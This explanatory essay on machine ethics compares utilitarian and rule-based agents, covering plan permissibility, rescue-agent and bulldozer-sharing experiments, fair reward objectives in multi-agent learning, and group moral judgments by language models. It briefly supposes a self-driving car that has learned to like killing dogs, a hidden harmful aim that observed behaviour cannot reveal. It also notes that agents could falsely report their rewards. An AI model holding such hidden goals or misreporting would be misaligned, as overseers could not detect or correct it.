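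Applying the doctrine of double effect requires knowing the agent's intentions, which utilities alone do not reveal. In an example from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, although both acted the same way with the same result. An act utilitarian would say that both acted rightly, but would have good reason to repair the car that likes killing dogs before it drives again. Someone who cannot see a system's intentions can still apply a utilitarian test to its behaviour, but cannot apply the doctrine of double effect.

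### Judging a whole plan

Most of these principles were first stated for single acts, but a robot usually carries out a plan with many steps. If a utilitarian robot judged each step separately, it could not wake a patient (utility −1) to give her a drug (utility +5). Lindner and colleagues therefore judge a plan by its final state. The designer must make sure that this state records anything that matters along the way, such as the patient's lost sleep.

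Under their rule against causing harm, a robot's plan is permissible only if every harm at the end would still be there whichever steps the robot had skipped. Suppose an alarm is keeping Ben awake, and a robot switches it off and later switches it on again. The alarm ends up on, as it was at the start, and skipping both steps would not have helped Ben. But skipping only the second would have let him sleep, so the plan is not permissible.

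The principles differ in how much computation they need. A program can check that a plan contains no act that is bad in itself by looking at each step once. If it checks for harm by trying every combination of skipped steps, it has to consider 2ⁿ versions of a plan with n steps, which is over a billion for 30 steps.

The utilitarian principle requires comparing a plan's outcome with every state that any plan could reach, which is at least as hard as planning itself. If a goal that has not yet been reached has a value of 1 and everything else has a value of 0, doing nothing is permissible exactly when no plan can reach the goal. A fast test for utilitarian permissibility would therefore also be a fast test for whether a goal is achievable. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), many planning tasks are PSPACE-complete, which makes them at least as hard as NP-complete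 problems and probably harder.

The same paper shows how quickly the number of plans grows. With 20 possible actions, an agent that can take one or two of them has 210 plans to compare, and one that can take any number has about a million. If the order of the actions also matters, as when a robot has to unlock a door before going through it, there are about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ plans. An agent can therefore often be sure that it is breaking no rule against particular acts without being able to show that its plan is the best one.

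*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) explains why a plan fails an ethical test by looking for facts that are both necessary and sufficient for the verdict. If the plan includes a lie, the explanation may simply be that lying is bad.

### Five rescue agents

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested how different combinations of welfare and rules affect an agent that already has orders to rescue one of five victims. The agent drives a rescue vehicle that holds two people on a 20 × 20 grid. It has to reach a victim within 45 units of time and then deliver them to a safe haven. Five hazard zones, each 4 × 4 cells, lie at random places on the grid, and entering a hazardous cell breaks a rule.

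This experiment involves utilitarian reasoning because the agent acts for several people and cannot always save them all. It is not a multi-agent experiment in the usual sense, because it has only one agent.

The five versions start with the same plan and differ in when they may change it.

| Agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No |
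| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian-Deontic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agents that stop for other victims compare the current state with a projected state s′, in which they have driven to a victim at most five cells away and picked that person up. The utility of a state is:

U(s′) = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

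For the Utilitarian agent, the hazard rule is thus a penalty. It changes course whenever U(s′) > U(s), where s is the current state. (It doesn't stop for victims inside hazard zones, but may drive through hazards to reach others.) The Utilitarian-Deontic agent treats hazards as a side constraint and stops for victim v only if:

Allowed(s, v) and U(s′) > U(s)

The Dutiful agent adds a condition about its assignment:

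Allowed(s, v) and CanStillSucceed(s, v) and U(s′) > U(s)

CanStillSucceed is true if the agent can pick up v and still reach the assigned victim in time. The Dutiful agent also makes at most one extra rescue per mission.

In the paper's illustration, the agent has orders to rescue John and comes near Sheila on the way. The Utilitarian and Utilitarian-Deontic agents turn aside for her and miss John's deadline. The Dutiful agent predicts that turning aside would make it miss the deadline, so it rescues John first and then picks up a third victim, Max.

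Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. In the first, entering a hazardous cell took six units of time instead of one. The Deontic agent completed its assigned rescue in 81.3% of runs and the Dutiful agent in 81.2%. The Amoral agent did so in 72.6%, although this was its only goal, because its direct routes led through hazards that slowed it down. The Utilitarian agent completed the fewest assigned rescues and took the longest. The Dutiful agent rescued the most people on average.

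In the second condition, hazards took no extra time but entering them still broke the rule.

| Agent | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% |
| Deontic | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-Deontic | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.1% |

The Amoral agent now always succeeded, since no two cells are more than 38 steps apart. The Deontic and Dutiful agents failed in 19% of runs, probably because the assigned victim was inside a hazard zone, as five random zones cover about 18% of the grid on average. The hazards harmed nobody in this condition, so obeying the rule prevented rescues without protecting anyone. A real fire or flood would presumably endanger the vehicle and its passengers, and the rule would then have some benefit to weigh against the lost rescues.

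### Was maximising welfare at fault?

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that the results show the limits of "purely utilitarian reasoning", but their Utilitarian agent considers only the next pick-up. If Sheila is four steps away on safe ground, the agent calculates a gain of 46 from collecting her, which is 50 for a passenger minus 4 for time. If John dies ten minutes later because of the detour, the agent's calculation does not include the 100-point penalty for his death.

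Suppose the detour to Sheila also leaves no time to save Max. Before counting time and hazards, rescuing John and Max but losing Sheila is worth 200 − 100 = 100, while rescuing Sheila but losing the other two is worth 100 − 200 = −100. An agent that applied the same formula to the whole mission would go to John first, as the Dutiful agent does, even without a rule about assignments.

The experiment supports this explanation. In the second condition, the Dutiful agent rescued 1.540 victims on average and the Utilitarian-Deontic agent 1.361. Both obey the same rule about hazards, and the Utilitarian-Deontic agent could have taken any route the Dutiful agent took, so it would have averaged at least 1.540 if it had maximised the number of rescues. Its lower score comes from poor planning, and the check on John's deadline helped the Dutiful agent partly by making it look further ahead. Planning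 a whole mission should also be computationally feasible here. There are only 325 orders in which to visit some or all of five victims, although trips to unload add more possibilities and the agent would need to know where everyone is.

The limit of one extra rescue may also have helped the Dutiful agent. A Utilitarian-Deontic agent that stops for two strangers has a full vehicle and can't take John until it has unloaded. Measuring how much the concern for the assignment contributed would require testing the deadline check and the limit separately.

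Better foresight would not make a utilitarian agent keep every assignment. If the detour saves Sheila and loses only John, the total is the same either way apart from time and hazards, and the agent will choose whichever rescue is quicker. The formula gives no weight to the fact that somebody is relying on the agent to fetch John. A utilitarian should count the harm if a broken promise would disrupt the rest of a rescue team, but someone who thinks the promise matters even when breaking it harms nobody needs a rule like the Dutiful agent's.

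### Rules when the outcome is uncertain

A side constraint is hard to state when an act only might break a rule. An agent that may never risk injuring someone can't drive. The usual solution is to forbid an act only when the probability of a violation exceeds some limit. But if the limit rises with the benefits of the act, as seems natural, the constraint starts to turn into a utilitarian calculation. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues describe this difficulty in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023). They implement a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which an agent imagines looking back on its choice from each possible outcome.

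In their example, a student is revising the night before a test. The university's automated library can identify a useful book from other students' loans, and can either recommend it or not. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and a 30% chance without it. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out how the library used their data.

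The program compares every outcome of one action with every outcome of the other. An outcome gives reason for regret if the other action led to a better outcome and was also the better choice in advance. If the library makes no recommendation and the student fails, it has reason for regret, because recommending the book would have raised the chance of passing to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If it recommends the book and the student still fails, it has no reason for regret, because it gave the student the better chance. The program chooses an action that never leads to regret or, if there is none, the action most likely to avoid it.

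The choice depends on how the designer represents the misuse of data.

| What counts besides 1 for passing | Value of recommending | Value of keeping quiet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| −1 if the others find out | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| −5 if the others find out | 0.29 | 0.30 | Keep quiet |

The choice changes at a penalty of 4.8, and a designer would find it hard to justify setting the penalty at 5 rather than 4. Kolker and colleagues also make the misuse of data a forbidden state. Recommending the book always uses the data, so it then always gives reason for regret. Keeping quiet gives no reason for regret if the student passes, which has a probability of 0.3, so the program keeps quiet. It would do so even if the other students could never find out.

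If utility on a single scale is all that matters, this procedure always selects the action with the highest expected utility, because every objection to that action can be answered. It differs from maximising expected utility only when the designer adds rules or ranks some kinds of utility above others. With a ranking, the smallest chance of a more important harm outweighs any amount of a less important benefit. If discovery ranked above passing, the library would keep quiet even if the chance of discovery were one in a million. Kolker and colleagues warn that such rankings therefore need careful handling.

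### Weighing the other agent's payoff

In a system of several agents, the effects of following a rule depend on what the other agents do. In *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give an agent a list of weighted values, such as its own money, the other agent's money and avoiding guilt. The agent argues for an action by citing the values that the action promotes. An opponent can object that the action damages a more important value, or that the other agent may not respond as hoped.

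They apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs from the first section with mutual defection as the baseline. Suppose the agent gives the other's money half the weight of its own.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 | −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the other agent cooperates, cooperating is worth 1 + 2p and defecting 3.5p. The agent should cooperate if p is below 2/3 and defect if it is higher. It therefore exploits a partner it trusts and helps one it doesn't, because cooperating with a defector gives the other agent a large gain at a small loss to itself, while defecting against a cooperator gives the agent a large gain at a small loss to the other.

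If an agent gives the other agent's payoff a weight above 2/3, cooperating is better whatever the other does, and if the weight is below 1/4, defecting is always better. A utilitarian uses a weight of 1, so it always cooperates. An agent with a weight above 2/3 or below 1/4 therefore doesn't have to model its partner's values. Between those weights, its choice depends only on which side of a threshold p is on.

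Guilt is a penalty for breaking a rule, here the rule against defecting on someone who cooperates. If guilt subtracts 1, the value of defecting against a cooperator falls from 3.5 to 2.5, and the half-selfish agent always cooperates. A completely selfish agent needs a guilt penalty above 2 to return cooperation. Even then it will defect against a defector, because the rule doesn't cover that case.

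The number of joint actions grows quickly with more agents, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that an agent can group joint actions by result. If public services survive as long as enough people pay tax, it doesn't matter to a taxpayer which of the others pay. When an action has several possible results, their formula uses only the result the agent hopes for and the worst result. This cautious estimate can lead a utilitarian agent to reject an action whose other results are nearly all good.

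They also looked at the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. A selfish proposer should offer very little, but a review they cite found that people offered 40% on average. In their model, a proposer that gives weight only to its own money makes a low offer, and one that gives most weight to generosity offers half. They relate these weights to field studies, in which people from societies that worked together in daily life tended to make larger offers. The match is encouraging, but they chose the weights to represent those societies and call the results preliminary.

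### Agents that judge one another

An agent may also need to evaluate what other agents have done. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier objected that earlier work on ethical agents had mostly considered each agent alone. They proposed a process that an agent can use to judge other agents' behaviour as well as its own. The process separates a theory of the good, which contains values and moral rules, from a theory of the right, which uses them to decide what to do.

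One principle of the right given in *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management* (Cointe, 2016) is that an action is right if it is possible, desired and not immoral. Each agent ranks several such principles, which can include double effect, in order of preference and uses them to evaluate its options. In a related paper, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier applied this process to agents that trade financial assets according to the moral preferences of the people they represent.

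Such judgments depend on the judge's principles. In the earlier hospital example, bringing Ann her painkiller at night produced more total welfare than waiting until morning. A robot that waited because a rule forbade it to enter wards at night acted wrongly by a utilitarian colleague's standard but rightly by its own. The colleague may also be mistaken about what the first robot knew. The colleague therefore has to judge separately whether the first robot followed its own principles and whether those principles are good.

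In *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents use these judgments to build an image of how ethically each other agent behaves, which can then guide cooperation. This could help with Regan's buttons, where Whiff needs a reason to expect Poof to push. If Whiff has often seen Poof do his part in joint plans, that is some evidence that Poof will push this time. A record of obeying rules would be less useful, since an agent can obey all its rules and still not push its button.

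Judges can also influence behaviour directly. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) had rule-based judging agents give feedback to learning agents that shared out energy in a simulated electricity grid. Several judges with different rules could evaluate the same learner, and the learners adapted to the judges' rules, including when the rules changed over time. Because a learner receives only the judges' feedback, a rule works like a penalty. The learner can learn to avoid a forbidden act, but the feedback does not remove that act from its options.

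## What happens when agents are built or trained to care about total welfare?

The rescue agents in the last section each worked alone. Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, tested six agents together and gave each one a version of Harsanyi's weighted sum. Each agent, called a fireboss, protects one region of a simulated park and controls one, two or three bulldozers. No single fire needs more than three. When a fire starts, the local fireboss can fight it alone or ask another fireboss for a bulldozer. Borrowing one puts the fire out sooner, but the fire keeps spreading while the fireboss waits for an answer, and the lender has fewer bulldozers if a fire starts in its own region. An agent's utility falls as its own region loses land, and total welfare falls as land is lost across the whole park.

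### Sharing bulldozers

Each fireboss multiplies its own utility by one weight and the others' utility by another, then takes the action with the highest sum. It doesn't know the others' utility functions, so it estimates them from past dealings. Hogg and Jennings tried five pairs of weights. To see what these imply, suppose that a loan raises the borrower's utility by g and lowers the lender's by c, that both agents know this, and that asking for a loan takes no time.

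| Type | Weight on own utility : others' | Asks for a loan if | Grants a loan if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 : 0 | g is above 0 | never |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 : 0.25 | g is above c/3 | g is above 3c |
| Balanced | 0.5 : 0.5 | g is above c | g is above c |
| Social tendency | 0.25 : 0.75 | g is above 3c | g is above c/3 |
| Selfless | 0 : 1 | never | g is above 0 |

The balanced agent is utilitarian because equal weights give the same ranking as the unweighted sum, whereas the selfless agent is not, because it leaves itself out of the sum. Balanced agents ask for a loan exactly when a balanced colleague would grant it, which is also when the loan raises total welfare. Agents with a selfish tendency often ask for loans that agents of the same type refuse. Agents with a social tendency ask too rarely, since they don't ask when g is between c and 3c, even though their colleagues would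 agree and total welfare would rise.

The experiments largely fit this pattern. Hogg and Jennings averaged their results over 12 random runs with two to six fires each. When all six agents had the same weights, the park lost the least land with balanced agents. Agents with a social tendency also did well, but selfless agents did worse because they missed chances to borrow. The two selfish types did worst because they spent time on requests that others refused. The differences were largest when each agent had one bulldozer and shrank when bulldozers were plentiful.

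When bulldozers were scarce, agents with a social tendency did very badly as individuals, although their park did fairly well. If six agents use the same weights, the park's loss is six times their average loss, so the two results cannot both be true of the average agent. The individual figures came from one sample agent, so the mismatch may be due to that agent having an unlucky region.

Hogg and Jennings then replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of a selfless or balanced group with selfish agents. The remaining selfless agents lost land quickly, because they granted every request they could and got nothing back. Balanced agents held up better because they kept a bulldozer when they needed it more. But the first few selfish agents improved the result for the selfless group as a whole, because they used bulldozers that would otherwise have stood idle in a group where hardly anyone asks for help.

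In the last experiments, agents could change their own weights. Before deciding, an agent considered how many bulldozers it had, the weather and how dangerous the fire was. It then chose how much weight to give the others, whom to ask, and whose utility to include in the sum. Both the agents and the park lost less land than with fixed balanced or selfish weights, and in some conditions an agent's result improved by almost 50%. Much of the gain came from speed, because a bad fire spreads while an agent works out the effects on all five colleagues, and these agents acted sooner by calculating less.

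Agents that also learned which colleagues had lent bulldozers did better still. But a single learning agent among five selfish ones gained very little, because none of the others were worth asking for a bulldozer.

### Learning from a summed reward

Hogg and Jennings wrote the weighted sum into each agent's decision rule. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the designer puts the sum into the reward instead and lets the agents discover which actions increase it. If agent i receives a reward rᵢ at each step, all n agents learn to maximise the expected value of

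(r₁ + … + rₙ now) + γ(r₁ + … + rₙ one step later) + γ²(r₁ + … + rₙ two steps later) + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Every agent receives the same number at each step, so this is a common-payoff game, and the agents can settle on an inferior equilibrium as they did in the climbing game.

They also face a problem called credit assignment. An agent sees the total rise or fall but cannot tell how much of the change it caused. Suppose three hospital robots make deliveries. In the first round, robot 1 makes a delivery worth 5, robot 2 makes one worth 3, and robot 3 stays idle. In the second, robot 1 gets stuck in a lift, robot 2 makes another delivery worth 3, and robot 3 makes a small one worth 1. The total falls from 8 to 4, so robot 3 has some evidence that idling leads to a higher total than working.

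The difference reward corrects this by subtracting what the total would have been if the agent had done nothing.

| Round | Robot 3's action | Summed reward | Difference reward for robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays idle | 8 | 8 − 8 = 0 |
| 2 | Makes a delivery | 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

Robot 3 now learns that working is better. With enough rounds, it would have learned this from the summed reward too, because robot 1's accidents would average out. But the noise grows with the size of the group. If 100 agents' results vary independently and by similar amounts, the other 99 together cause about ten times as much random variation as any one agent does.

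Subtracting this amount never changes which action is best for the group, because the amount doesn't depend on what the agent does. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments work for the same reason, and Garrido-Merchán pairs them with the "counterfactual baseline" of reinforcement learning. But the designer must be able to work out what would have happened without each agent, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible in a real hospital.

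Difference rewards don't solve the coordination problem either. If neither Whiff nor Poof is pushing his button, Whiff's difference reward is 0 for leaving his alone and 0 − 6 = −6 for pushing it, so he doesn't push and the pair keep the inferior result. Each agent is also learning about partners who are changing, and Garrido-Merchán points out that an independent learner faces an ordinary decision problem only while the others' behaviour stays fixed.

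### Learning beside a selfish partner

A designer can also write other moral views into the reward. The table shows what each kind of learner receives for cooperating or defecting in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. The rule-follower is the last section's selfish agent with guilt, which here loses 3 if it defects on a partner who cooperates.

| What the learner maximises | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | Partner defects: cooperate / defect |
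|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 3 / **5** | 0 / **1** |
| The sum of both payoffs | **6** / 5 | **5** / 2 |
| The product of both payoffs | **9** / 0 | 0 / **1** |
| Its own payoff, under the rule | **3** / 2 | 0 / **1** |

A selfish partner learns to defect on the utilitarian learner, which always cooperates, so the utilitarian gets 0 and the selfish partner gets 5, as in the first section. A rule-follower or a learner that maximises the product would defect in return. This protects it, but each player then gets 1, for a total of 2 instead of 5. With a utilitarian partner, both kinds of conditional learner soon find that cooperating is best, and the total is 6. Two conditional learners may end up both cooperating or both defecting, depending on how they start.

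A constant defector can exploit a utilitarian learner only if cooperating with a defector still raises the total. In the table it does, because 5 + 0 is more than 1 + 1. If a betrayed cooperator lost 4 instead of getting 0, the total would be only 1, so the utilitarian would defect too. But two utilitarians would then have a coordination problem, since each should cooperate only if the other is likely to. The balanced firebosses had some similar protection from exploitation, because lending a bulldozer they badly needed would have lowered the total.

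A more far-sighted utilitarian might also defect for a while to teach its partner to cooperate. Two rounds of defection against a defector lower the total by 6. If the partner then cooperates, the total is 1 higher in each later round than it would have been, which makes up the loss after six rounds. A learner that treats its partner as a fixed part of its environment would never discover this strategy.

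Partly altruistic learners can also avoid exploitation. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, studied a learner that maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus a weight a times the logarithm of its partner's. They call the objective proportional fairness. With a = 1, it ranks outcomes by the product of the payoffs. Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, and S the payoff of a cooperator whose partner defects. They proved that when T is greater than R, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if

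a ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so suppose we add 1 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. T, R and S are then 6, 4 and 1, and the weight a must be at least 0.29, compared with 2/3 for the agent in the last section that added payoffs. A smaller weight is enough because the logarithm counts a partner's loss more heavily when the partner has little left.

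The two kinds of learner also differ in whom they help. With a weight between 0.29 and 0.63, the logarithmic learner cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. The half-selfish agent in the last section did the reverse. But the logarithmic learner's behaviour depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the payoffs. With the original payoffs, a learner that maximises the product of the two payoffs defects against a defector. If everyone's payoffs are 1 higher, the product is 1 × 6 = 6 when it cooperates with a defector and 2 × 2 = 4 when it defects, so it cooperates.

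### Some agents clean and others eat

Two games have become standard tests of cooperation among learning agents. In Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent cannot clean and collect apples at the same time. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain, and never grow back in a patch that agents have stripped bare.

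An agent that maximises the summed reward in Cleanup gets the same reward whichever agent eats the apples. Xu and colleagues trained seven agents to maximise this sum and another seven to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the agents' rewards, with full weight on every agent. By the end of training, the first group collected about 40 apples per episode in total, and the second collected about 120.

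The agents also divided the apples very differently under the two objectives. Under the plain sum, only two of the seven agents learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 as one agent takes everything, was near 0.8. With seven agents, it would be 0.71 if two split all the apples equally and 0.86 if one took them all. Under the sum of logarithms, all seven collected similar amounts.

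The agents trained to maximise the total had the right goal but failed to learn how to achieve it, reaching only a third of the second group's total of at least 120. Xu and colleagues give a plausible explanation based on credit assignment. An idle agent receives the same reward as the two harvesters, so it has little reason to try harvesting. Their fair objective divides each agent's learning signal by the reward that agent already expects. An agent that collects nothing therefore gets a strong signal to improve, while the harvesters' success has less influence on the other agents.

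A further result supports this explanation. When Xu and colleagues varied the weight that agents gave each other's logarithms, the total was highest at 0.7 and lowest at full weight. The total was also lower at 0.2 than at 0.7, because the agents had too little reason to clean the river. With a second learning algorithm the best weight was 0.5, but training was so unstable that this result is hard to interpret.

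The evidence has other weaknesses. The fair version of the main algorithm departs from its mathematical theory, according to the paper. The episodes lasted only 100 steps, so agents that started near the apples had an advantage. There were also plenty of apples for the seven agents, and the fair objective might help more or less when apples are scarce.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, found a similar pattern with only two agents. Each agent maximised the following function of its own and its partner's total discounted rewards:

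u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here, a is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ controls its concern for equality. With ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and lower values penalise inequality more. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. They made the cleaning tool fail half the time to make the game harder, and trained each pair ten times for 50,000 episodes.

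| What each agent maximises | Total reward per step | Equality of rewards | Equality of cleaning work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Own reward, with a penalty for inequality | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Summed reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | **0.31** | **0.77** | **0.74** |

In the last two columns, 1 means perfectly equal. The summed reward raised the total by half compared with selfish training, but in all ten trials one agent did the cleaning and the other ate nearly everything. Agents trained on the combined objective shared the cleaning in nine of ten trials. They did only slightly more cleaning overall than the agents with the summed reward, but produced far more apples.

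The comparison with the plain sum changes two things at once, because the agent has a preference for fairness and also gives its own reward a weight of only 0.3, which puts most of the emphasis on its partner. With the settings used in Cleanup, an agent assigns a value of 10 to an outcome in which each receives 10. The value is 6.3 if the agent receives 16 and its partner 4, but 11.0 if the agent receives 4 and its partner 16. The agent therefore prefers this last split to an equal one. When Wei and colleagues varied the settings, a stronger preference for fairness divided the rewards and the work more evenly but did not change the amount of cleaning, whereas a moderate increase in altruism did increase it. Some of the advantage over the plain sum may therefore come from giving the partner extra weight.

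In Harvest, agents trained on the combined objective reached a total of 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for agents trained on the summed reward and 0.49 for selfish agents. Fairness mattered less there, because even selfish agents divided the apples almost equally. The comparison used a single random seed, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gap.

A utilitarian designer can learn from both papers that the reward used in training doesn't have to be total welfare, even if the aim is to maximize it. The designer can train agents on a fair objective and use total welfare only to judge the result.

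An unequal split of apples between software agents doesn't matter morally unless each agent collects for a different person. In that case, a designer who maximises the total has decided that some people's robots will work for others. If the agents could transfer apples, they could still specialise and share the harvest afterwards, but Cleanup doesn't allow this.

### Choosing how much fairness to train for

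The sum, the product and the minimum are special cases of one formula, called α-fairness, which engineers first used to share network capacity. It replaces each agent's utility x by

U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or ln x if α = 1

and adds up the results. With α = 0 this is the ordinary sum. With α = 1 it ranks outcomes by the product, and as α grows it approaches the minimum. In the three-plan example with its original numbers, plan A scores highest when α is below about 0.22, plan C when it is between 0.22 and 1.87, and plan B when it is higher. The designer can therefore choose any degree of concern for the worst off.

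The slope of U, which is x^(−α), determines how much a small gain for each agent counts in learning. If one agent expects 20 apples and another expects 5, a small gain for the second counts twice as much as an equal gain for the first when α is 0.5, four times as much when α is 1, and eight times as much when α is 1.5.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built this formula into two algorithms in which agents update their behaviour one after another. Each agent accounts for the changes earlier agents have just made, and a penalty or limit keeps every change small. They proved that an idealised version never makes the objective worse from one round to the next, and that any behaviour it settles towards is a Nash equilibrium. However, the agents may still settle on a poor equilibrium, and the proof requires positive rewards and agents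 that can see the whole state of the game.

In tests with α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, higher values generally led to a more equal division of apples. In Harvest, the fair algorithms also collected slightly more apples than the same algorithms trained on the sum. Xu and colleagues describe the fair algorithms' advantage in the total in Cleanup as "minimal", and the earlier proportional-fairness method did better there than the new fair algorithms.

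These results make the gap between 120 and 40 apples look much less general. The earlier paper had suggested trying a newer algorithm for the summed reward, and this experiment in effect did so. Its episodes lasted 500 steps instead of 100, so the totals are not directly comparable. But how far a summed objective falls behind evidently depends a great deal on how the agents learn, while the more equal division of apples appeared in both experiments.

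Training became unstable when α was above 1. The algorithms add a small constant, 0.1, to each agent's expected reward before computing its weight. If one agent's expected reward is 0 and another's is 20, a gain for the first counts about 200 times as much as an equal gain for the second when α is 1, and about 2,850 times as much when α is 1.5. An agent that has not yet learned to find apples can therefore dominate the group's training, and random changes in its results disturb the whole group.

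### What a simulation assumes about utility

In all these games the designer knows each agent's utility because they wrote it. Hogg and Jennings explicitly assume that the firebosses' utilities are comparable and that an acre lost in one region counts the same as an acre lost in another. The apple games assume that an apple is worth the same to every agent. If one robot's owner counted each apple as 100 points instead of 1, agents trained on the summed reward would mostly serve that robot, although the apples are the same. With α at 0.5, the robot's gains would count ten times as much as before. With α at 1, the change would make no difference, because rescaling one agent's utility doesn't affect which outcome has the largest product.

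Scaling every agent's payoffs equally can disrupt some methods of training cooperation. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied selfish learners that reward or penalise one another. In an earlier method called MATE, agents send each other tokens of a fixed value. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. A token worth 1 is just enough to make cooperation the better choice. Doubling every payoff leaves the dilemma unchanged, but the token must then be worth 2.

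Altmann and colleagues tested how changing the size of the rewards during training affected cooperation in four games, with 20 runs each. Cooperation under MATE fell significantly in every case but one. Two other methods, including one that learns its incentives, also had trouble in several games. A total-welfare objective would at least rank the outcomes the same way after such a change, since doubling everyone's utility doubles every total.

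The paper's own method, DRIVE, uses differences between the agents' rewards instead of fixed tokens. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected announces its reward, and a neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the announced one. Both then adjust their rewards by that difference. In a prisoner's dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of the defector and its victim, so even a selfish agent prefers to cooperate. The method kept working under most of the changes, though it occasionally did worse when rewards came close to zero.

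DRIVE works only if agents report their rewards truthfully, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could impose unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation. Training on a summed or fair reward also requires knowing each agent's true reward. This is easy in a simulator that records how many apples each agent has, but a hospital cannot directly measure how much a patient minds waiting. The owner of a robot that competes for the lift also has good reason to exaggerate how urgent the robot's errand is.

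## Do language models judge in a more utilitarian way in groups?

The learners in the last section pursued total welfare because a designer had put it into their reward formula. Language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, usually have no such formula. Researchers measure how utilitarian a model is by asking it to judge moral dilemmas, as psychologists do with people. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models the same dilemmas, alone and in groups. The groups were more willing to approve of harming one person to benefit many. Psychologists had already observed this rise in approval, called the utilitarian boost, in human groups.

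The result matters to anyone who builds a system from several language models, because a test of one model may not predict what a group of its copies will recommend. But it is much less clear that the groups added up welfare, since they could approve of a harm without doing so.

### How to measure a moral judgment

Most studies use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. The respondent rates the harmful act from 1 to 7, and researchers treat a higher rating as more utilitarian. A personal dilemma involves direct physical harm, like pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, and an impersonal one involves indirect harm, like throwing a switch to divert the trolley. Keshmirian and colleagues' conference poster gives an example in which a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease and has no legal way to stop him. The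 doctor considers poisoning him in the personal version, and pressing a hospital override that will automatically kill him in the impersonal version. The same people live and die in both versions, so an act utilitarian has no obvious reason to rate them differently.

A high rating can mean that the respondent cares about the people saved or doesn't much mind killing. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Guy Kahane and colleagues published in 2018, separates these attitudes with nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). According to *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which applied the scale to single language models, five statements measure impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone even when it requires personal sacrifice. One is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if donating it would help others a great deal. The other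 four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to harm someone for the greater good. A utilitarian should agree with both kinds of statement, while someone who would sacrifice a stranger but never gives to charity scores high only on instrumental harm.

The CNI model, which the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues developed, separates three influences on a decision: consequences, norms and a preference for inaction. It assumes that a respondent does whatever has the best consequences with probability C. Otherwise, the respondent follows the relevant moral norm with probability N. A respondent who does neither stays inactive with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. In a sacrificial dilemma, acting has the best consequences but a norm forbids it, so the probability of acting is:

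C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If C is 0.3, N is 0.5 and I is 0.6, the probability of acting is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.44. The questionnaire also includes dilemmas where consequences and norms favour other combinations of acting and not acting. The table shows how often a respondent with these values would act in each kind of dilemma, and how that changes when one value changes.

| | Both favour acting | Only consequences favour acting | Only the norm favours acting | Neither favours acting |
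|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 79% | **44%** | 49% | 14% |
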